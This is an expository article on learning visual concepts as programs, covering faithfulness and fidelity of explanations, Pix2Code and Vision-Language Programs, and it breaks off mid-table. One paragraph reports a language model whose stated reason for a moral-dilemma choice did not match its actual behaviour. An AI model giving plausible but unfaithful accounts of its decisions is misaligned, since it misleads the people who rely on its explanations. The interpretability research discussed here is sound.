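# Programs as explanations of learned visual concepts, and their translation into plain language by language models

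## Concepts written as programs, and what there is to check

Visual concept learning is a machine learning task in which a system receives a small set of labelled images and has to find the rule behind the labels. This rule is called the concept, such as "all objects are cubes" or "there are three gray objects". Any image that satisfies the concept is a positive example, and any image that doesn't is a negative one.

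The task predates modern neural networks. Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition* contains puzzles of twelve drawings, six of one kind and six of another. The solution to each puzzle is a description that distinguishes the two groups, such as "has a smooth border". The average person solves about 47 of 99 puzzles, according to figures cited in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026).

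Newer benchmarks replace the drawings with computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. For one of these, *CURI*, Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020) generated 14,929 concepts and built exercises around them. In each exercise, the learner infers a concept from a support set of five positive and twenty negative images, then labels a query set of the same number of new images. Several rules often fit the examples. For instance, one group of positive scenes fits "all objects are blue and have the same size", "all objects have the same colour" and "there are fewer than four objects" equally well.

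An ordinary neural classifier learns a concept by adjusting its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels. It can then label new images, but it contains no statement of the rule. Language models have begun to recover some rules from weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), two language models each translated a small game-playing network into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. That network was an easy case because a language model had written its weights directly, following an explicit plan, and had left about 96% of them at zero. Ordinary training leaves almost none at zero. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given networks that the researchers had trained on three new games, it recovered where things are on the board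 but mostly missed how the game works.

A concept program states its rule explicitly from the start. It is executable, and returns true when an image satisfies the concept and false otherwise. The learner writes it in a domain-specific language (DSL), a programming language kept small so that searching through its programs is feasible. The language's building blocks are called primitives. Some are built in, such as `forall`, `exists`, `count` and `eq?` (which tests whether two values are equal). Others are useful combinations that the learner has found and stored for reuse.

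Such a program usually runs on a list of objects and their attributes rather than on pixels. A neural network, the object extractor, first produces this list from the image. *Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner of this design, while *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses a general model trained on images and text for perception.

### One program, run by hand

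Suppose the extractor has processed an image of three objects and returned this list, with size, colour, shape and material in that order:

```
Scene A
  1: large, cyan, cube,     metal
  2: small, cyan, sphere,   rubber
  3: small, cyan, cylinder, metal
```

Scene B is identical except that object 3 is gray. A concept program for "all objects are cyan" might look like this in pseudo-code:

```
all_cyan(scene):
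    forall object in scene:
        eq?(colour of object, cyan)
```

On Scene A, `eq?` compares the colour of object 1 with cyan and returns true, then does the same for objects 2 and 3. `forall` returns true only if every test does, so the program returns true and the image counts as positive. On Scene B, the first two tests return true, but the third compares gray with cyan and returns false, so the program returns false. Neither run uses size, shape or material, which anyone can confirm by changing them and rerunning the program.

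The program is as easy to edit as it is to run. Replacing `forall` with `exists` makes it accept any scene with at least one cyan object, including Scene B. The code also settles cases that the English leaves vague. Under the usual definition, `forall` returns true on an empty list, so an image in which the extractor finds no objects is a positive example of "all objects are cyan", although few people would read the sentence that way.

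Pix2Code represents attributes as numbers, and the readable names are a convenience. Its program for this concept tests whether a certain entry in each object's list equals 7, and a separate key links 7 to the word "cyan".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A program like `all_cyan` can look like an explanation of how the system sorts images without being an accurate one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often run together. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still defines faithfulness in almost the same words.

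An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the prediction was based on that reason. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no reason at all. They also argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Asking readers whether `all_cyan` seems a sensible account of a classifier therefore measures only how plausible the account is.

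In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a working definition in which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who has seen a classifier accept Scene A and has been given the explanation "all objects are cyan" should predict that it will reject Scene B. Without the explanation, they would have little basis for a prediction, because the classifier might be responding to the number of objects or the presence of a cube.

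Mayne and colleagues turn this into a score. An observer predicts the model's answers once with the explanation and once without it, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

```
gain = (accuracy with - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)
```

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third of the possible improvement. For the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, with other language models as the observers, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were exchanged, it chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on its plausible explanation would have predicted the wrong answer.

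Asking an observer to predict outcomes on related inputs is a better test of an explanation than asking whether it persuades them. But an observer can still predict well from an explanation that names the wrong cause if the wrong and right causes occur together in the test cases.

### Where the program is the model, and where it is not

An English sentence about a learned concept can count as true of the system only if four conditions hold: the program matches the model's decisions, the program's symbols match the image, its rule is the intended concept, and the sentence matches the program. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

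In some systems the concept program is the classifier, so it cannot fail to match the system's decisions. The extractor produces a list, `all_cyan` runs on it, and the value it returns is the system's answer. In others, a neural network does the classifying and somebody later fits a program to its behaviour, so the program can fail to match the network's decisions. Rule extraction, which draws logical rules out of trained networks, is of this second kind.

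*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation fitted separately to a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the model everywhere, it could replace the model. A model constrained to a readable form is its own explanation, so the explanation describes what the model actually computes.

The usual measure for a fitted program is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the program and the model it describes give the same answer. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) states it as a formula:

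```
fidelity = (1/n) × (number of the n inputs on which program and model agree)
```

Accuracy compares a program's answers with the correct labels. For fidelity, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) instead uses the model as the oracle, so the program must match the model's mistakes too. Suppose a network accepts any scene in which at least two of three objects are cyan, and its proposed explanation is the program `all_cyan`. If ten out of 100 test scenes have exactly two cyan objects, the program and the network disagree on those ten, so fidelity is 90%. If the correct concept is "all objects are cyan", the program's accuracy is still 100%.

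The figure also depends on the test scenes. Replacing those ten with scenes that are entirely cyan or contain no cyan raises fidelity to 100%, even though the program and the network stay the same. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that even complete fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Rudin's main example counts against this assumption. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The fitted model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may depend on race only through them.

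One way to check a program is to replace the part of the network it describes with the program itself. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this with attention heads, the components of a language model that set how much each word draws on the others. They had a language model write a Python program for each head and measured how much the program's attention pattern overlapped with the head's. With the best program for each head, the mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in the larger Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

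Replacing heads with programs gives stronger evidence than overlap, but it still needs a control. In TinyLlama, one of the models, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Up to that point, the replacement could not show that the programs had captured anything the model needed. In GPT-2, the best-fitting program for 95.8% of the heads was written for a different head. General-purpose programs can match a head's pattern well without being detailed accounts of that head.

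If the program is the classifier, the step from object list to answer needs no such comparison. This is the strongest argument for concept programs, but it has two limits. First, the object extractor is still a neural network, so the program explains what happens to the list but not how the list was produced. Second, somebody has to confirm that the displayed program made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other.

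In the solver that Langenfeld and colleagues built for Bongard's puzzles, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes candidate programs. If any of them labels at least nine of ten training drawings correctly, the best ones vote on the new drawings. If none does, the model labels the new drawings itself after reasoning in words. A program explains the answers only in the first case. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the correct rule in words, its programs were nearly as accurate as the model alone, labelling 82.1% of held-out drawings correctly compared with 83.5%, and the combination reached 86.5%. Langenfeld and colleagues prefer programs because a model's stated rule may be to separate spirals from other shapes when its labels depend on some other cue, whereas the connection between an executed rule and the outcome can be checked.

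### Symbols, intentions and sentences

A symbol's grounding is the connection between the symbol in a program and what it responds to in images. Nothing in the program guarantees this connection. If the extractor also labels green objects "cyan", `all_cyan` can return true for a scene with a green cube in it, even though every step of the program is correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that learns to stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because either is a reason to stop, the symbol `red_light` can come to respond to pedestrians too without causing any wrong decisions in training. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the road, it can drive on with a pedestrian in front of it.

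People tend to miss this kind of error because in ordinary programming the programmer decides what a name means. Here, training determined the meaning of a name that a person chose.

A program with sound symbols may still compute the wrong rule. Suppose the intended concept is "all objects are metal", but by accident the positive images in the support set contain only cyan objects and every negative image contains an object of another colour. `all_cyan` then labels every example correctly, but it is a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples without being the intended concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same sort, but its performance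 fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position instead of shape.

Testing on a query set will not expose a shortcut if the set contains the same accidental correlation as the training examples. Reading the program can expose it, because the word "cyan" will appear where the reader expected "metal". A neural classifier offers no such sign. But the reader has to know which concept was intended, and the data alone do not determine that. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder.

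The last thing to check is the English translation. Most people do not read code, so some systems ask a language model to paraphrase the program in a sentence meant to describe what it computes. "There is a cyan object" is fluent, but it is a wrong paraphrase of `all_cyan`. The sentence is true of both scenes, while the program returns true for scene A and false for scene B, so only scene B reveals the mistake. A round-trip test automates the search for such scenes by rebuilding a program from the sentence and comparing its behaviour with the original's. It can catch a bad translation, but not a bad program. If the program also counts green objects as cyan, or if the intended concept was "all objects are metal", then "all objects are cyan" is an exact paraphrase that still misinforms the reader.

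## Pix2Code: learning a lambda-calculus program for each concept

Pix2Code learns a concept from labelled images and writes it as a program, which it then uses to classify images. Wüst and colleagues, most of them at TU Darmstadt, presented it at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Earlier program learners had mostly worked on symbolic inputs, such as lists and text. Wüst and colleagues wanted to learn from images and produce concepts that a person could inspect and correct. They also used language models to translate seven of the programs into English, so Pix2Code raises the questions of whether a program describes what a system has learned and whether an English sentence matches the program.

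### From an image to eight numbers per object

The object extractor adapts Pix2Seq, a neural network that detects objects by generating a sequence of tokens. For each object, four tokens give the edges of a box around it and a fifth gives the kind of object. Concepts about colour and material need more than one label per object, so Wüst and colleagues trained the network to output the same box several times, each time with a different attribute. A fixed rule then merges boxes whose coordinates agree to within 7 and assigns all their attributes to a single object.

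Each object ends up as a list of eight numbers: four coordinates, then size, colour, shape and material. With invented coordinates, Scene A and its three cyan objects would look like this:

```
object 1: [ 40, 62, 118, 140,  1, 7, 0, 1]   large, cyan, cube, metal
object 2: [150, 95, 181, 126,  0, 7, 1, 0]   small, cyan, sphere, rubber
object 3: [210, 70, 242, 104,  0, 7, 2, 1]   small, cyan, cylinder, metal
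```

Position numbering starts at 0, so colour is at position 5, where 7 means cyan. The meaning of a number depends on its position, so 1 means "large" at position 4, "blue" at position 5, "sphere" at position 6 and "metal" at position 7.

Wüst and colleagues trained one extractor on 2,000 random images of flat shapes and another on 2,000 images of rendered solids. The training data gave the correct box and attributes of every object, so people had fixed what each number should mean before concept learning began. On new images of the same kinds, the extractors scored 97.8 and 98.8 out of 100 on a standard detection measure. The flat-shape extractor was weakest on small shapes, scoring 75.4 on a stricter version of the measure.

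### Reading a program from the inside out

The DSL has 24 functions and constants, plus the integers 0 to 9. Some are logical (`and`, `or`, `not`), some compare or calculate (`eq?`, `gt?` for "greater than", `+`) and many handle lists (`index`, `map`, `count`, `forall`, `exists`). Each has a type that specifies what it accepts and returns. For example, `eq?` takes two integers and returns true or false, so the search skips programs that add its result to a number. Nothing in the language refers to colour, shape or images.

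Programs take the form of lambda calculus, a notation for functions that need no names. The expression `(λ (x) ...)` is a function that takes an input `x` and returns whatever follows. A function comes before its inputs, so "3 equals 3" is `(eq? 3 3)`. With its variables renamed, Pix2Code's program for "all objects are cyan" is:

```
(λ (scene)
  ((λ (attr value)
     (forall (λ (obj)
       (eq? (index attr obj) value))))
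   color cyan scene))
```

It is easiest to start at the innermost brackets and work outwards:

1. `(index attr obj)` reads the entry at position `attr` in one object's list.
2. `eq?` compares that entry with `value`.
3. `(λ (obj) ...)` turns the comparison into a test that can run on any object.
4. `forall` runs the test on every object and returns true only if all of them pass.
5. `(λ (attr value) ...)` leaves the attribute and its value open, so the middle of the program is a template for "all objects have this value of that attribute".
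6. The last line fills the template with colour, cyan and the scene.

On Scene A, the program reads position 5 of each object, finds 7 three times and returns true. Pix2Code's program for "all objects are cubes" is the same except that the last line supplies `shape` and `cube`. It returns false on Scene A because object 2 has a 1 at position 6.

The raw output is harder to read because it has 5 and 7 in place of `color` and `cyan` and no variable names. It refers to a variable by counting outwards through the enclosing λs, so the comparison in the middle is `(eq? (index $2 $0) $1)`. A person needs the key to the numbers and some practice with this notation to understand the program.

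### How the search finds a program

Even a small language allows far too many programs to try them all. Pix2Code takes its solution from DreamCoder, a general program learner that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built for tasks such as sorting lists and drawing pictures. They estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. DreamCoder learns to reduce both breadth and depth.

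A library reduces the depth of the search. It starts with the DSL's primitives and grows as the system stores useful combinations as new ones. A neural network, which Wüst and colleagues call the code model, reduces the breadth. From a task's labelled object lists and the program written so far, it predicts how likely each primitive in the library is to come next. The search extends the most promising partial programs first. The system runs each complete program on every list in the support set and accepts it as a solution only if it gets every label right.

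Several programs may pass. Ellis and colleagues rank them with Bayes' rule:

```
P(program | examples, library)  ∝  P(examples | program) × P(program | library)
```

For a task like this, the first factor on the right is 1 if the program fits every label and 0 otherwise. The second factor therefore ranks the programs that fit, and it is larger for those that are shorter when written with the current library.

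Wüst and colleagues trained the system for 15 rounds, each with three phases. In the wake phase, the system searches for programs that solve the training tasks and keeps up to five for each task. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that recur in those programs and stores a fragment as a new primitive if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. In the dreaming phase, it combines primitives at random and runs the resulting programs on made-up object lists. This produces tasks with known solutions, and the code model trains on them and on the solutions from the wake phase.

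The system learns without the concepts' names or the correct programs, but it does need the positive and negative labels. Wüst and colleagues trained this part of the system on perfect object lists and used the extractor's own output only for testing.

### A library that builds on itself

One of the most general functions that Pix2Code learned from CURI is called `f0`, and others build on it:

```
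f0  = (λ (attr value) (forall (λ (obj) (eq? value (index attr obj)))))
f1  = (f0 5)
f8  = (f1 6)
f18 = (f1 0)
```

`f0`, the template from the cyan program, tests whether an attribute has a given value in all objects. `f1` fixes the attribute at position 5, so it means "all objects have the colour ...", with the colour unspecified. `f8` supplies 6, the number for purple, and means "all objects are purple". `f18` means "all objects are gray".

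Such layers can shorten programs enough for a search to find them. DreamCoder's library lets it sort a list with five function calls. Ellis and colleagues calculate that the same program needs 32 calls in the original primitives and that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

The library also changes how the system ranks explanations. Before `f8` is added, "all objects are purple" requires several nested functions. Afterwards it requires one symbol, so it ranks higher in every later task whose examples it fits. Two copies of Pix2Code trained on different tasks could therefore return different concepts for the same 25 images, each correct on all 25.

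The learned functions have numbered names, so a reader who sees `f8` in a longer program has to trace it back through `f1` to `f0`. Another system, LILO, uses a language model to name and document such functions.

### Results on RelKP and CURI

Wüst and colleagues tested Pix2Code on two benchmarks. They made the first, RelKP, from Kandinsky Patterns, which are images of flat triangles, squares and circles in three colours and three sizes. Its 200 concepts concern relations between two to six objects, such as "there are two pairs of objects with the same shape". The second, CURI, uses rendered scenes of two to five solids. CURI has one random split into training and test concepts, and eight harder splits that withhold something from training. In one of these, the training concepts never combine certain colours with certain materials, such as green with metal. In the counting split, the 47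 test concepts combine properties and numbers in new ways.

The neural baseline comes from Vedantam and colleagues, who made CURI. The baseline turns each image into a vector, then averages the vectors of the positive support images and those of the negative ones separately. It gives a new image the label of the nearer average, without producing a rule.

The scores below are balanced accuracy in percent, which is the mean of the accuracy on positive query images and the accuracy on negative ones. A system that always answers "no" therefore scores 50. Pix2Code sometimes finds no program in time, and Wüst and colleagues then give it a score of 50. For the two right-hand columns, they replaced the images with perfect object lists.

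| Test | Baseline, images | Pix2Code, images | Baseline, perfect lists | Pix2Code, perfect lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelKP | 59.69 | 90.05 | 91.36 | 91.01 |
| CURI, random split | 66.68 | 71.54 | 73.73 | 74.16 |
| CURI, new colour and material pairs | 67.85 | 87.35 | 78.18 | 87.47 |
| CURI, longer concepts than in training | 65.24 | 72.37 | 75.07 | 74.21 |
| CURI, counting | 62.19 | 55.52 | 70.56 | 58.34 |
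| CURI, median of the eight harder splits | 67.74 | 76.57 | 75.38 | 78.71 |

With images as input, Pix2Code performs best in every comparison except counting. On counting, it found programs for an average of only 16 of the 47 test concepts, and those programs scored only 65.73%.

On the random split, Pix2Code found programs for an average of 5,777 of 8,389 test concepts, or about 69%. It offers no explanation for the rest. The result depended heavily on chance, as three training runs that differed only in their random starting point solved 4,936, 5,389 and 7,005 concepts.

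### Where the advantage comes from

The two right-hand columns show the results with perfect object lists. The baseline gains almost 32 points on RelKP and matches Pix2Code, which gains one point. The large difference on RelKP therefore came almost entirely from the object lists rather than the programs. The extractor had learned from images in which every object's attributes were labelled, while the baseline had to learn to interpret images from the concept labels alone.

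On CURI, the object lists account for part of the difference. The gap on the random split shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.4, and the gap between the medians on the harder splits shrinks from 8.8 to 3.3. An advantage of more than nine points remains on new pairs of colour and material. Programs ought to help most there, because a test for green can be combined with a test for metal as easily as with any other test.

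The baseline was also heavily undertrained. To save computing time, Wüst and colleagues trained both systems on 100 concepts per CURI split, and they gave the baseline 1,000 training steps. Its training took about 18 minutes, against 13.5 hours for Pix2Code. Vedantam and colleagues had trained the same kinds of network on their full training set for a million steps. On a random split, these networks labelled about 87% of query images correctly (again as balanced accuracy), more than the 81.75% Pix2Code reached on just the concepts it solved. On counting, the networks reached between 76% and 81%, depending on their design.

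The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they show that neural networks can learn these concepts. Wüst and colleagues show only that, with few training concepts, a system with a trained object extractor and a program search does better than a briefly trained network that has neither. The case for the programs as explanations has to rest on something other than accuracy.

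### Scenes with more objects

Programs have a clearer advantage when test scenes contain more objects than the training scenes. Wüst and colleagues made test sets for two CURI concepts, "all objects are cubes" and "all objects are metal and one is gray", with five, eight and ten objects per scene. Each set has 100 positive and 100 negative scenes. They again used perfect object lists, and they retrained the baseline to accept ten objects.

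| Objects per scene | Cubes: baseline | Cubes: Pix2Code | Metal and gray: baseline | Metal and gray: Pix2Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 (original CURI) | 77.19 | 100 | 60.00 | 96.94 |
| 5 | 70.33 | 100 | 52.50 | 100 |
| 8 | 57.83 | 100 | 52.17 | 89.00 |
| 10 | 56.00 | 100 | 54.17 | 89.17 |

On scenes of ten objects, Pix2Code's cube program still gets everything right, while the baseline does only slightly better than guessing. The program still works because `forall` runs the same test on each object, however many there are. Someone who had read the program could have predicted this result without running it, which is a good sign in an explanation, whereas no one could have predicted the baseline's decline from its weights.

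In one of the three runs on "metal and gray", Pix2Code learned a program that fit the support images but did not express the intended concept. The published averages and spreads imply that this program scored about 91% on the original scenes, 100% on scenes with five objects, and 67% on scenes with eight and ten. Testing it only on the five-object scenes would not have revealed the error.

This test also cannot show whether the learned program includes the part about gray. Every negative scene contains a rubber object, so the simpler program "all objects are metal" would score 100% on each of the three new sets.

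### Choosing among programs that fit

The clearest wrong program is one that Wüst and colleagues print themselves. The intended concept is "there exists an arbitrary object and there exist three other objects that are blue". Pix2Code's program, in slightly simplified form, is:

```
(λ (scene)
  (gt? (count (map (λ (obj) (index color obj)) scene) blue) 2))
```

From the inside out, `index` reads an object's colour, `map` does this for every object and collects the results in a list, `count` counts the blue entries, and `gt?` tests whether there are more than two. The program therefore means "there are at least three blue objects". It accepts a scene with three blue objects and nothing else, but the intended concept also requires a fourth object.

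This program scores 100% on the test scenes because no negative example for the task contains only three blue objects. CURI has eight colours, and if colours and scene sizes from two to five are equally common, about one random scene in 2,000 consists of exactly three blue objects. Twenty random negatives would include such a scene about 1% of the time. Since the two rules agree on every labelled image in the task, no learner could have used the labels to tell them apart. Pix2Code chooses between them by preferring programs that are short when written with its library. The program it found is also the simpler rule, and a person shown the same images might well have chosen it too.

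Vedantam and colleagues, who designed CURI, expected such ties. Their appendix lists other rules that fit the support set for some sample tasks. In one task, the intended concept is that every object is purple and has an x-coordinate below 8. The top three rules on the list are all ways of writing "all objects are purple", and together they hold about 99.5% of the probability. The intended concept is not among the top five. The images in another task fit the rule that, for every object, the number of objects with its shape equals the number with a y-coordinate of 6.

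Vedantam and colleagues say that an ideal learner would not choose one rule. It would let every rule that fits vote on each new image:

```
P(image is positive | examples) = sum of P(rule | examples) over all rules that accept the image
```

Here too, shorter rules have more weight before the learner sees any examples, and each extra symbol reduces a rule's weight by about 18%. If two rules are about equally probable and disagree about an image, this learner reports a probability near one half. Pix2Code instead uses only its top program and answers yes or no. The program fully describes how Pix2Code will answer, but not whether another rule fitted the examples equally well. The system already keeps up to five programs per task during training, and showing these to the user too would at least reveal when the examples fit more than one rule.

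Pix2Code's accuracy on solved concepts suggests that it often picks a wrong program in such ties. With perfect object lists on the random split, the programs it found averaged 83.31% on the query images, although every one fitted its whole support set and the intended concept would have scored 100%. If the wrong programs did no better than guessing on the query images, a third of all the programs would have to be wrong to produce that average. If they did better than guessing, the share would be higher. Errors in the object lists have little effect, since the average is only slightly lower, at 81.75%, when Pix2Code works from images.

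Better-chosen examples would help. For some tasks, CURI takes a rival concept that also fits the positive images and draws negatives from scenes that fit the rival but not the target. With "more than two blue objects" as the rival, this would select exactly the scenes that were missing. But twenty negatives cannot cover every rival. Vedantam and colleagues also score models on 44,787 scenes per task, because a strong model can get every answer right on a small query set without having learned the concept. Wüst and colleagues report only accuracy on the query sets.

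### Two revisions by hand

A wrong program is at least open to repair. Wüst and colleagues tried two repairs, one that deletes primitives and one that adds them.

Wüst and colleagues built CURI-Hans, a small dataset with eight training concepts and a single test concept, "there exists a cube and all objects are metal". Every object in the positive support images is also cyan, but objects in the query images can have any colour. Both Pix2Code and the baseline learned to some degree that the objects had to be cyan, and scored poorly. Wüst and colleagues then deleted from Pix2Code's library the number for cyan, the number for the position of colour and every learned function that used either. After they briefly retrained the code model, its score on the query images rose to 100%.

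Even this simple deletion took some preparation, because the usual encoding uses the same number for several things. For example, 7 is both the colour cyan and the position of the material entry, so deleting it would also have made "metal" hard to express. Wüst and colleagues therefore first gave every attribute value its own number. Deleting a number still does not strictly forbid a rule, because the language contains `+` and a program can write 5 as 4 + 1. But this makes the rule longer, and so less likely to be chosen.

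The repair is also crude because the revised library can no longer directly express the four of the eight training concepts that mention a colour, such as "all objects are blue". This did not affect the test, since colour was irrelevant to the one remaining task, but a system that had to keep working on other concepts would have lost half of what it was trained to do.

To make this repair, the user had to know that the concept doesn't involve colour, but didn't have to know the whole concept. The program shows that the system relies on cyan, but not that this is a mistake. A user who doesn't know whether cyan matters at least learns that this is something to investigate, which is more than the baseline offers.

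Wüst and colleagues conclude from the 100% score that the revised system appears to have captured the true concept. Given what happened with the blue objects, a perfect score on one task is weak evidence for that. Reading the revised program would be a better check.

The second repair addresses the counting split, where Pix2Code had scored below the baseline. Wüst and colleagues wrote four new primitives that count the objects with a given size, colour, shape or material. After one more round of training, accuracy rose from 55.52% to nearly 90%.

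The language could already express everything the new primitives do. The one for colour combines `count`, `map` and `index` in the same way as the program for three blue objects. The new primitives shortened the search by turning a combination that the system had to discover piece by piece into a single step. This suggests that Pix2Code had failed because it lacked a convenient way to count, not because it could not perceive numbers of objects.

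The human contributed more in this case. Every test concept in the split involves counting, so the four primitives nearly described the test. Wüst and colleagues gave the baseline no comparable hint, so the 90% can fairly be read as the joint result of Pix2Code and an expert who knew what was missing. Users who correct a system in their own field may often know this too, but they could not add such knowledge to a neural network as directly.

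### What the programs explain

Wüst and colleagues conclude that Pix2Code's concepts are interpretable. Their evidence is seven programs, each shown next to the intended concept and a language model's English translation. They didn't test whether readers could say what a program does, predict its answer for a new scene or find a mistake in it. All seven programs scored 100% on the test scenes, while the average program on the random split scored 81.75%, so these examples show the system at its best. The thousands of other programs may be longer or stranger. Wüst and colleagues concede that lambda calculus is hard for novices and that complex programs can become deeply nested.

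Each program is itself the classifier, so its fidelity for the step from object list to answer is 100%, even when the rule is wrong, and no reader has to confirm this. The program for three blue objects, for example, describes the system's behaviour exactly, although it gets the intended concept wrong.

The program describes neither the code model, which is a neural network, nor the extractor. The code model only influences which program the search finds and plays no part in labelling new images, but the extractor helps determine every answer.

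Errors by the extractor can also change which program the system learns. A solution must fit every support example, so one mistake in one object list can rule out the intended concept. The search then returns either a program that fits the faulty list or nothing. Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot handle noise from the extractor.

The problem is more serious with photographs than with rendered solids. In a small trial on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Wüst and colleagues gave Pix2Code 25 example images for each of seven concepts. It found programs for five. Those for "there exists a dog" and similar concepts scored between 89% and 93% on 100 test images, but the one for "there are three persons" scored only 68%. It found no program for the other two concepts, "there exist two dogs" and "there exists a book or a teddy bear". Wüst and colleagues attribute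 this to noise in the object lists. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, by mostly the same researchers, identifies this dependence on specialised detectors as Pix2Code's main limit and uses a general vision-language model for perception instead.

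## Vision-Language Programs: a vision-language model supplies the symbols

Pix2Code can only express attributes that its object extractor learned from labelled images, such as colour and shape, whereas a Vision-Language Program (VLP) can contain almost any word, including "surfboard", "holding" or "birthday cake". For each task, a pretrained vision-language model generates words that might be relevant, then detects which of them apply to each image. A search combines the words into a concept program. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, by Antonia Wüst and five co-authors, describes the method. It appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

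### From images to a grammar

The learner usually starts with six or ten positive images and the same number of negative ones. It gives them all to the vision-language model and prompts it for a set number of objects, properties and actions, such as ten objects, five properties and ten actions for photographs of people using things. Photographs of birthday parties might yield the objects "birthday cake" and "candles", the property "lit" and the action "blow".

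Wüst's team call this step symbol grounding, but so far the system has only a vocabulary. A function called `get_objects` makes the connection between words and images. It sends one image to the same model, together with the vocabulary, and asks which objects are present and which properties each one has. The answer is a list:

```
[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]
```

A second function, `get_actions`, returns actions with their participants, such as `[holding, person, surfboard]`. The system collects these lists for all support images before the search begins.

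Everything else in the DSL is ordinary code. `exists_object` and `exists_property` check whether a word is in a list, other functions count, and `and`, `or`, `xor` and `not` combine the results. A grammar specifies what may go where:

```
bool   → exists_object(list, object)
list   → get_objects(image)
object → birthday cake
```

Every program starts as an unfilled `bool`, a placeholder for a true-or-false value. The search replaces it with an expression the grammar allows, then fills any gaps in that expression until none remain.

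### Weighting words and ranking programs

Each rule in the grammar has a weight, and the search tries programs with high weights first. The rules for functions all have equal weights. A word's weight depends on where it occurs in the support set:

```
w(word) = (n_pos / N_pos) × (n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg))
```

Here `n_pos` and `n_neg` are the numbers of positive and negative images in which the word occurs, and `N_pos` is the total number of positive images. The first factor is high if the word is common among positive images, and the second is high if it is rare among negative images. A word that never occurs in a positive image gets a weight of 0.01.

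Suppose there are six positive and six negative images, and the model reports these words:

| Word | Positive images | Negative images | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| birthday cake | 6 | 1 | 6/6 × 6/7 = 0.86 |
| candles | 6 | 3 | 6/6 × 6/9 = 0.67 |
| person | 1 | 1 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.08 |

The program "there are candles" labels nine of the 12 images correctly, and "there is a birthday cake" labels 11 correctly. If no negative image contains both, "there is a birthday cake and there are candles" labels all 12 correctly. The final ranking puts accuracy first and uses weight only to break ties, so VLP chooses this program even though the weights of its two words multiply to only 0.57.

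Unlike Pix2Code, VLP doesn't require a perfect fit. It returns the best program it finds within a time limit, which was ten seconds in the main experiments. Longer searches tended to overfit, finding programs that fit the support images better but new images worse. VLP also needs no training and builds no library.

In the preprint of *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, the weights are probabilities. The CVPR version leaves them unnormalised, because normalising them would penalise words from longer lists. Compared with equal weights for all words, the formula changed average accuracy by only -0.9 to +1.1 points, depending on the model. It also gives the lowest possible weight to a word that occurs in every negative image and no positive one, even though combining that word with `not` would make a perfect rule.

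### Results on five datasets

Three of the five test datasets follow the format of Bongard's puzzles but use photographs. Bongard-HOI has 166 concepts about people interacting with objects. Bongard-OpenWorld has 200 tasks with concepts such as "lighthouse by sea". Bongard-RWR represents 60 abstract ideas from the original puzzles, such as "triangular objects". The other two datasets provide ten positive and ten negative examples per task. COCOLogic has ten logical rules about everyday photographs, such as "a dog or a car, but not both". CLEVR-Hans3 has three rules about rendered solids, such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere".

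Wüst's team compared VLP with direct prompting of the same model. In direct prompting, the model receives the support images, writes a rule in English, and then answers yes or no to whether each query image follows it. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent over the five datasets, followed by the number of points VLP gained or lost on each. The CVPR figures match those in the preprint.

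| Model | Direct | VLP | HOI | OpenWorld | RWR | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
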